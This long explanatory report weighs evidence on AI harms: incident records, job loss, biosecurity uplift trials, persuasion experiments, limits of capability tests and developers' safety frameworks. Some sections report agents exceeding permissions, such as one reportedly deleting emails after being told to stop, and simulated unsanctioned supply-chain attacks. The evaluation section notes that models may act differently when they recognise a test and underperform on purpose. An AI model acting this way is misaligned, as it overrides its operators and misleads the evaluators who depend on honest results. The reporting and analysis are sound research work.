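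Researchers also can't easily use one collection to correct the other. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* points out that the collections' conflicting definitions make comparable research difficult. Mandatory reporting may eventually fill some gaps, but Booth notes that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious or safety-critical events.

### What the records are good for

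Incident records can show that a kind of harm happens, often how it happens, and roughly how the mix of reported harms is changing. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database. In its data, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by systems that weren't capable or robust enough fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. MIT says the models agree with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but advises treating the trends as indicative.

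The table sorts nine kinds of harm by the evidence for them. The examples come mainly from Atherton's roundup and the OECD monitor, and many remain allegations.

| Harm | State of evidence | Example | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Recorded in use | The Taiwanese romance scams | How much money the criminals would have taken without AI |
| Sexual images made without consent | Recorded in use | Two men in Galicia allegedly made and shared images of 22 women | How many victims never find out or never report it |
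| Cyberattack | Recorded in use | A suspected Chinese state-linked group used Claude against roughly 30 targets | Total losses, and how much AI added to them |
| Unauthorised acts by agents | Recorded in use | The attack on Hugging Face | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| Discrimination | Recorded, but disputed in size | Meta's AI-assisted layoffs allegedly fell more heavily on staff on protected leave | How many decisions are affected, and whether the AI or the managers caused the difference |
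| Self-harm after chatbot use | Recorded, but disputed in cause | GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt | What would have happened without the chatbot |
| Job loss | Recorded, but disputed in size and cause | Weaker employment among young workers in exposed jobs | Whether AI or another change explains the gap |
| Biological weapons | Shown only in tests | Tests of whether models can speed up dangerous research | Whether the help is enough for someone to produce and use a weapon |
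| Permanent loss of control over AI | Argued from theory | Bostrom's paperclip scenario | Whether any system could and would resist every attempt to stop it |

The categories describe the evidence for each harm, not its importance. Some rows fit two categories. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for biological weapons development, so there is a record of attempted misuse but not of an AI-assisted biological attack.

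There is little doubt that AI-enabled fraud and sexual images are causing harm, but the source is harder to trace. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton told him that when a scam runs on Facebook, reports name Meta but rarely the tool that made the video. This makes prevention harder because nobody can ask a developer to fix a safeguard without knowing which model the criminals used.

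Discrimination is also hard to measure, because the people it harms may not notice it. An applicant whom a hiring tool ranks too low usually sees only a rejection, and may not know that software was involved. A pending case, for example, alleges that Eightfold AI's tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. Booth reports that discrimination incidents in the AI Incident Database fell in 2025, but this could mean less discrimination, less detection or just less interest from journalists.

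Whether a chatbot caused someone to self-harm depends on what would have happened without it. Atherton's roundup has 11 entries about chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. A conversation log in which a chatbot encourages a delusion is strong evidence that the product behaved badly, but weaker evidence that it caused the user's death, since people in crisis often have several problems at once. Chatbots are also so widely used that some people who harm themselves will have talked to one by coincidence. To separate coincidence from cause, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use the product, or find a pattern in the conversations that predicts harm.

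### Young workers and the dispute over cause

Incident databases are nearly useless for measuring job loss. When an employer decides not to hire a beginner, there is no event for a journalist to report. Atherton's roundup has only five entries on economic and employment harm, including a dispute over software that allegedly replaced nurses at a New York hospital. Economists measure job loss with payroll data and surveys instead.

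The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, whose 2025 paper compared young workers to canaries in a coal mine. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This finding concerns one group of workers rather than the whole labour market, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

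A relative gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these people lost their jobs. Suppose two groups each start with 100 jobs. If the exposed group falls to 81 and the other stays at 100, the gap is 19%. If the exposed group falls to 97 and the other grows to 120, the gap is also about 19%, but the exposed group has lost only three jobs.

The 2025 paper found that beginners in exposed occupations suffered while their older colleagues did not, which is what one would expect if AI were the cause. Chatbots are fairly good at the textbook knowledge that beginners bring to a job, and worse at replacing what people learn from years of practice. A general slump in software or customer service should have hurt older workers in those occupations as well.

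The main rival explanation considered here is remote work. Jobs that a language model can help with are mostly done on a computer, and many can also be done from home. A company with a scattered workforce may find it harder to train beginners, who learn partly by sitting next to someone, and may therefore prefer experienced staff. It can also recruit abroad. Remote work and AI would both lead to young workers losing out while older ones keep their jobs, so the age difference isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

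A better test is to look at jobs where only one of the two causes is present. If remote work is responsible, beginners should also be struggling in remote jobs that AI barely affects, and the gap should disappear in AI-exposed jobs that people have to do on site. The Stanford economists tried something like the second check in their 2025 paper by leaving out occupations suited to remote work, and the gap remained. This is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap, and classifications of jobs as "remote" or "exposed" are approximate.

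Another problem is that counts by occupation track jobs rather than people. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job may be unemployed or may be teaching mathematics for a decent salary, and either way the count of young programmers falls by one. Data that followed recent graduates by subject would better show how much harm the missing jobs do.

The evidence supports saying that young workers in exposed occupations have fared worse than their peers and that AI is a plausible partial cause. It doesn't yet support a figure for jobs lost to AI, and forecasts shouldn't be used as a substitute. For example, the McKinsey report on the OECD monitor estimates that AI and automation could force about 11 million American workers to change occupation by 2035, but changing occupation is not the same as being out of work.

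### Which harms should come first

People who agree on most of this evidence still disagree about priorities. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. In March 2023 they issued a statement responding to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They argued that the harms of AI are already occurring and result from the choices of people and companies, and that regulation should address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts attention away from the companies.

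Others give catastrophe the highest priority, or close to it. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a short statement calling the prevention of human extinction by AI a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't claim in it that extinction matters more than fraud or bias. The usual argument for putting extinction first is that it can't be reversed, whereas society can compensate a fraud victim or repeal a bad law, so even a modest probability justifies a lot of prevention.

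*Nature* objected to this emphasis in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that when the possible damage is very large, the bar for taking a risk seriously should be low. This is persuasive, since people inspect nuclear reactors without waiting for an accident. But it does not settle how much to spend, and a low bar would also mean taking many imagined catastrophes besides AI seriously.

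Some researchers reject the choice between working on present harms and working on catastrophic risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing and near-term AI could affect existential risks from other known sources, even without superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also links the two, because it describes many smaller harms combining into a collapse. On either view, work on present harms partly addresses catastrophic risk, though better checks on bank transfers won't do much about an engineered virus.

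Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a fourth position in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity or the internet did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about the future. Since nobody can predict which harms will be serious, they prefer policies that make society resilient to many of them. For phishing, this would mean relying more on email filters and other defences around the recipient than on a model's refusal to write the message.

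The disagreement between this position and the catastrophic one depends partly on how quickly harm would occur. Institutions can learn from early incidents if dangerous uses spread slowly, but that is not enough if one system can do irreversible damage before anyone has adapted.

Which harm comes first depends partly on who is making the list. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about existential risk nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes the prospects for poorer countries. It points to misinformation in Kenya before large language models arrived.

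### Do warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms?

The charge that warnings distract from present harms combines at least three claims: that warnings make the public care less about those harms, that they divert institutions' attention, and that they divert money. Each claim needs different evidence, and here only the first has been tested directly in an experiment.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

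The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

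The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the smaller increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If people had a fixed supply of worry, concern about immediate harm should have fallen. Across the groups in the third experiment, people consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

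One result did suggest that headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after correction the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. A small effect on this measure remains possible, but the experiments give no consistent evidence of distraction.

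The experiments can't show how years of such headlines affect people. Participants read five items and answered questions straight away, whereas the critics are worried about a lasting public conversation. The samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were balanced for gender and ideology but not drawn at random from the population. Participants could also rate both risks nine out of ten, but a minister with time in the legislative timetable for only one bill has to choose between them.

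The distraction claim is more plausible when applied to the attention of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Some facts fit this argument. The EU's code for general-purpose models attaches its systemic-risk duties to four large-scale dangers, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on environmental impact declined between 2022 and 2025.

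Neither fact shows that catastrophic warnings were the cause. Developers' staff interviewed by Reuel and colleagues gave other reasons for the silence, such as politics and fear of looking bad. Some institutions have also continued to address other harms. A House of Lords committee called concerns about human extinction exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material and disinformation, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute, which many people associate with extreme risks, also studies emotional reliance on chatbots. A proper test would trace how particular legislatures and agencies set their agendas and which topics they dropped when they took up catastrophic risk.

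News coverage is another kind of institutional attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of coverage have risen while others' have fallen. A falling share is poor evidence that journalists have been distracted from a theme, because shares add up to 100% and one theme's share can fall when another gets more coverage, even if journalists write just as many articles about the first.

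There is even less evidence that work on catastrophic risk takes funding away from work on present harms. Hoes and Gilardi trace this concern to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Confirming it would require showing that funders who paid for work on catastrophic risk would otherwise have paid for work on present harms. Some donors might have funded neither, or given the money to malaria prevention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists funding among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open. Competition for a fixed government research budget seems likely, because a grant to one project is not available to another, but the size of the effect is unknown.

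### Hypothetical risks that were documented in 2026

The risk of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes is no longer mostly hypothetical, though it was reasonable to describe it that way in 2023, when these arguments took shape. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, incident records from 2026 include an agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails after she told it to stop, and a Claude model that reportedly compromised a real company's infrastructure during a security test (AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*).

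The records also include more serious deliberate misuse. In July 2026 a criminal reportedly used a language model to run a ransomware attack on a company's database. In September Anthropic reported that Iranian military, Russian and Houthi users had used Claude for purposes including drone development and tracking US naval vessels. In November 2025 it had disclosed the espionage campaign listed in the table, in which Claude Code reportedly automated 80–90% of the intrusions.

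These cases weaken the argument that future risks can be ignored because nothing like them has ever happened. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. In the recorded agent cases, a system exceeded its permissions in a particular setting, and no record describes a system that people could no longer shut down. The UK's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in simulation, where GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the tests, according to the OECD monitor. How far such behaviour would go outside a test depends on the system's permissions, the safeguards around it and how quickly somebody notices.

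## What a test result says about harm in the world

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking two questions about any evaluation: what did it measure, and which claims does that support? Both questions apply to the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra. For claims about harm, a short formula makes the second question easier to answer.

### Attempts, success and damage

For a deliberate harm such as fraud, one can write:

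expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

The added harm from AI, or marginal risk, is this product in a world with the AI minus the same product in a world without it. The formula works for accidents if one counts uses instead of attempts and multiplies by the chance that a use goes wrong.

A large rise in a model's capability may increase expected harm very little. Suppose burglars try to rob 200 office safes a year. They get into the building unseen 10% of the time, and then have to open the safe. A new model scores 90% on a test of opening safes, up from the previous model's 20%. But the burglars could already learn from online videos, which let them open 80% of the safes they reached. With the new model they open 90%. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 8% to 9%. If each successful burglary causes $5,000 of harm, the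 expected harm rises from $80,000 to $90,000 a year.

A small rise in a model's test score can lead to a large rise in expected harm. Suppose a gang sends a million fraudulent emails a year, one in 1,000 succeeds, and the average loss is $500. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. A new model scores 92% on a test of email writing, up from 88%, and now writes just well enough that the gang stops checking each message by hand. The gang then sends ten million emails a year, and 1.1 in 1,000 succeed, so the expected harm rises to $5.5 million. If the gang had kept sending a million emails, the better writing would have added only $50,000.

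The three terms also affect one another. For example, the extra emails may reach poorer people, and if the average loss fell to $300, the total would be $3.3 million. There are few or no past catastrophes from which to estimate any of the terms, so for catastrophes the total would be a guess, and the formula is mostly a way to organise one's thinking.

Different kinds of study inform different terms:

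| Kind of study | Number of attempts | Chance of success | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Nothing direct | Whether the model can do one part of the task | Nothing direct |
| Uplift study | A hint, if it measures time or cost saved | How much AI changes people's success at the tasks in the study | Usually nothing |
| Field study | How often people use the system, and for what | How often things go wrong in ordinary use | The consequences, if researchers follow people for long enough |

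OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. A high score would show that a model can help interpret such data, but someone trying to do harm might be stuck on a different part of the work.

AI-written phishing emails that are only as effective as an expert's don't raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, but their low cost can raise the number of attempts. A test that measures only the success rate would miss that increase.

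### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint on the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and real-world risk. Benchmark results in this field have been alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. This result doesn't establish that the model can help someone with little laboratory experience.

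*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, in which people were assigned at random to work with or without AI. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could not use language models. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

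The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main result depended on three of them: growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried the gene for a green fluorescent protein. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

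Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These counts are too small to show that AI made no difference, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. So few people finish all three that one or two lucky participants can change the result considerably.

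Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed success rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The results for individual tasks were more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group.

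After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate for completing the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial therefore supports only the claim that mid-2025 models probably didn't triple novices' chance of success at laboratory tasks like these. The models may have doubled it, left it unchanged or slightly reduced it. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25. They overestimated how well novices would do in general, but that ratio is just inside the trial's interval, so they may have been right about the effect of AI.

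The trial informs only part of one term in the formula, the chance of success. Participants didn't have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial also couldn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage it would do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The average effect on a group of students may also be a poor guide to what a determined person with some training could do.

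### Why the result may already be out of date

AI helped novices much more when the work was on a screen. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet.

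The 4.16 isn't directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 1.42, because answering a question correctly is different from completing a practical task. Zhang and colleagues also describe a roughly fourfold rise on one benchmark as the most extreme case, so their overall figure probably isn't a simple ratio of average scores. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the help novices get with written problems doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

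One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by doing something or watching it done. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Another explanation is that novices used the models badly or couldn't recognise wrong answers. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly visual. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

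A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis in which researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right fragments from a supplied set, a step that needs no manual skill.

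The original analysis made the practical work look like the main obstacle, but it may have understated the success rate for that step. It counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct fragments, of whom only 12, or 21%, finished the task. Many of the 56, however, had requested both correct and incorrect fragments, then used the incorrect ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the practical step could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

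Bad advice therefore probably contributed to the poor results, though 17 people who made the right choices still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. A trial with current models could therefore find a larger effect. But transcripts from 2025 can't show how much larger, because a novice with better advice still has to carry out the work.

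### Persuasion in conversation and in elections

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the human interaction layer, with 6,923 participants. The researchers were mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

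The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. The AI also produced 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 when unrestricted and 12 when limited.

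Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and participants were poor at telling when their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a fundraising firm. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 7 pence. It is hard to call this result harmful, but the experiment measures an ability to persuade that people could also use to sell a fraudulent investment.

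Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Even the effect that lasted doesn't measure an effect on an election. A shift of 1.9 points on a scale of agreement with a policy doesn't mean that 1.9% of people would vote differently, and many voters disagree with their party on particular policies. The participants had also chosen to take part in paid research, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot for that long, and those willing to do so might already support it.

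Whether a chatbot changes an election result also depends on how many voters it reaches and how close the race is. Suppose a constituency has 50,000 voters, a campaign gets 1,000 of them to talk to its chatbot, and 2% of those switch from its rival. The campaign gains 20 votes and the rival loses 20, which changes the winner only if the campaign was behind by fewer than 40 votes. If the rival has an equally good chatbot, the two effects may largely cancel out.

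The experiments raise more concern about general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use each week and sometimes ask about politics. If a widely used model favoured one side, a very large number of conversations could all push people in the same direction. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues want researchers to study this and how often talking to an AI replaces other political persuasion, which may itself be misleading.

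### When a failed test counts as reassurance

Developers often use capability tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous. If the chance of success were zero, expected harm would be zero however many people tried and however much damage a success would do. Developers could then release the model without knowing either of those quantities.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this use of tests depends on two assumptions. One is that if a model doesn't show an ability under test, it probably can't cause harm with that ability. The other is that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does, so that developers have time to respond.

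*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the assumption that no demonstrated ability means no harm into several parts. One is that testers have thought of every relevant way the model could do harm. Another is that they have chosen a proxy task, a safe substitute for the dangerous one, that any model capable of the dangerous task could also do. Suppose a model fails to write a laboratory procedure from memory, and testers conclude that it can't help a novice. They are wrong if the novice can download a procedure and needs the model only to find out why an experiment failed.

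Finally, testers must get the model to show what it can do, which they call elicitation. If they do this poorly, they can badly underestimate the model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded in 5% of cases. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The model then succeeded in 71% of cases at the first attempt, and in all of them with several attempts.

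Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound. This is right if an upper bound means proof, but failing to find an ability can still be useful evidence that a model lacks it. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their methods would reveal such an ability four times out of five. If they don't find it, the chance falls to about 5%. If their methods would reveal it only one time in 20, the chance falls only to about 19%. Testers have no reliable way to know how often their methods would reveal the ability. Even a 5% chance may be too high if the ability could lead to a pandemic.

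Many tests elicit a model's abilities poorly because they use a single prompt and score a single reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that such tests can underestimate the danger, since a person can question several models for hours and refine a plan. The tests can also overestimate it, as when novices get less out of a model than it achieves by itself. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and could deliberately perform badly.

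Incomplete elicitation is a smaller problem when assessing misuse than when assessing AI systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than criminals at getting harmful help from a model. They can have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further on the dangerous task. These advantages mostly disappear if someone publishes or steals the model. The harm from an AI system that pursues harmful aims by itself is limited by what the system can do, which may be more than any tester has brought out.

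### Whether warning signs come first

Under their safety policies, developers often set early-warning thresholds below the level of real danger, test models at intervals, and prepare stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before sophisticated malicious ones, so testers can watch for the simpler skill.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities may appear in a predictable order, but say that nobody can rigorously justify relying on this in general. An early sign of a dangerous ability might share a cause with it and appear at the same time. The sign might also come first, but so soon before the ability that a model passes one round of tests and is dangerous by the next. A better elicitation method could reveal both at once in a model that people had considered safe.

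Discovering a dangerous ability late is more serious if an AI system can cause harm before its release. If the risk is misuse, the developer can still decide not to release the model. But that decision may come too late if the model itself acts against its developer's wishes during training or testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment, so damage before release is no longer only theoretical.

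The case against relying on warnings is still partly an argument from ignorance. It shows that a sudden jump in ability is possible, but not how likely one is. Frequent tests and wide safety margins reduce the risk, and a record of accurate forecasts would give some reason for confidence. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that there will be enough generations of models to build such a record before a dangerous model appears.

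### Capability gained after the test

A model can also become more capable after testing, even if the model doesn't change. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three sources of such gains in *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

Users can give a model more computing power when it answers, so that it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and combines them. With one such method, Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers usually have less control over downloaded models than over models they keep on their own servers. If a criminal can get similar results from a downloaded model by paying for more computation, a refusal by the best commercial model gives less protection.

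Users can also build a better system around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. The state-linked group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 also relied on a complex system built around the model. Designing such a system takes skill, but once someone publishes the design, others can copy it easily.

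The third source is a restricted asset, such as classified data or special hardware. A government that has collected undisclosed software flaws might use them to make a model far more dangerous than its developer could discover in testing. Only a few organisations have such assets, and because the assets are secret, their effect is hard to estimate.

These gains mean the chance of success in the formula can rise after the developer has measured it. The original model still matters. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems built on top of leading models add little to what the models can already do, and that elaborate systems often work better with stronger models. Their examples are mostly successes, so they don't show how much a typical modification helps.

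They suggest that testers ask what a particular kind of actor could get from a model with given resources in a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of the model's ability. A tester might then conclude that a lone criminal with $1,000 and a month probably couldn't use the model for a certain attack. This is more useful than a statement that the model lacks the ability, because others can see when the assumptions no longer hold. For instance, if computation becomes ten times cheaper, someone should repeat the test.

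### The case for testing anyway, and for testing in the field

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts many criticisms of AI tests. Scores can be hard to interpret, the questions may have been in a model's training data, and companies often don't publish enough detail. But he argues that governments will make decisions about AI whether or not they have good evidence, and that ignoring imperfect tests leaves them with even less. People who dismissed test results have also repeatedly been wrong about what AI would be unable to do.

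This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon testing, but it doesn't answer the narrower objection that a failed test can create false confidence. A decision-maker who mistakes weak evidence for proof of safety may do worse than one who knows the question is open. Manheim partly addresses this objection by asking evaluators to say exactly what they did and what the result implies, and by asking firms and governments to decide how they will act on it. Barnett and Thiergart also want testing to continue, and they would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims and have outside experts check the justifications.

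*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes much more testing in real settings to supply the missing terms in the formula, which more openness about existing tests wouldn't provide. It distinguishes a system's immediate output from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. For example, a benchmark can measure whether an AI assistant summarises a document accurately, but not whether employees then stop reading the documents or whether their work gets better or worse.

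Schwartz and colleagues propose that evaluators first work out with the people affected what problem they are studying and what they would expect to happen otherwise. The evaluators would then combine red-teaming with field testing. A red team might find that the summarising assistant omits warnings from long safety reports. A field test in several offices could show how often this happens and whether employees notice.

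Field testing works best for common and reversible harms. It is slow, and some effects appear only after a product has spread widely, when the harm may already have happened. For biological attacks, the best available evidence will probably come from laboratory trials with safe substitutes, repeated as models improve.

The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Judging by METR's account, experience could make later trials faster, and AI companies could pay for them through a common fund.

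## How developers and deployers act on results

Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the safety testing of AI models still takes place inside the companies that build them. A company's safety framework is its written plan for acting on the results. It sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results call for a response and what that response is. A deployer, such as a bank or a city office, has to decide whether to use a particular system on particular people.

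### The steps of a safety framework

Developers first choose which risks their safety frameworks cover, and their choices differ. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. A result like Hackenburg and colleagues' finding on persuasion could therefore trigger a formal review at Google DeepMind but have no consequence under OpenAI's framework.

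The second step is to set a threshold. OpenAI has two: a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two abilities, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. One is finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

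These definitions don't specify a test score, so someone has to judge whether the test results satisfy them. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and ask experts to examine the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards are adequate. It can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and then releases, restricts or withholds the model.

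### Who decides and what binds them

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 |
| Main trigger or document | High and Critical thresholds | Regular risk reports | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Leadership, with approval from the board and a trust in some cases | Internal governance councils |
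| Outside review | At the company's choice | Required for some risk reports | At the company's choice |

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

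A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company's pause may not make anyone safer if a careless one takes over its customers and staff. But the new condition removes the commitment when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A company can also nearly always find a rival close enough to justify continuing.

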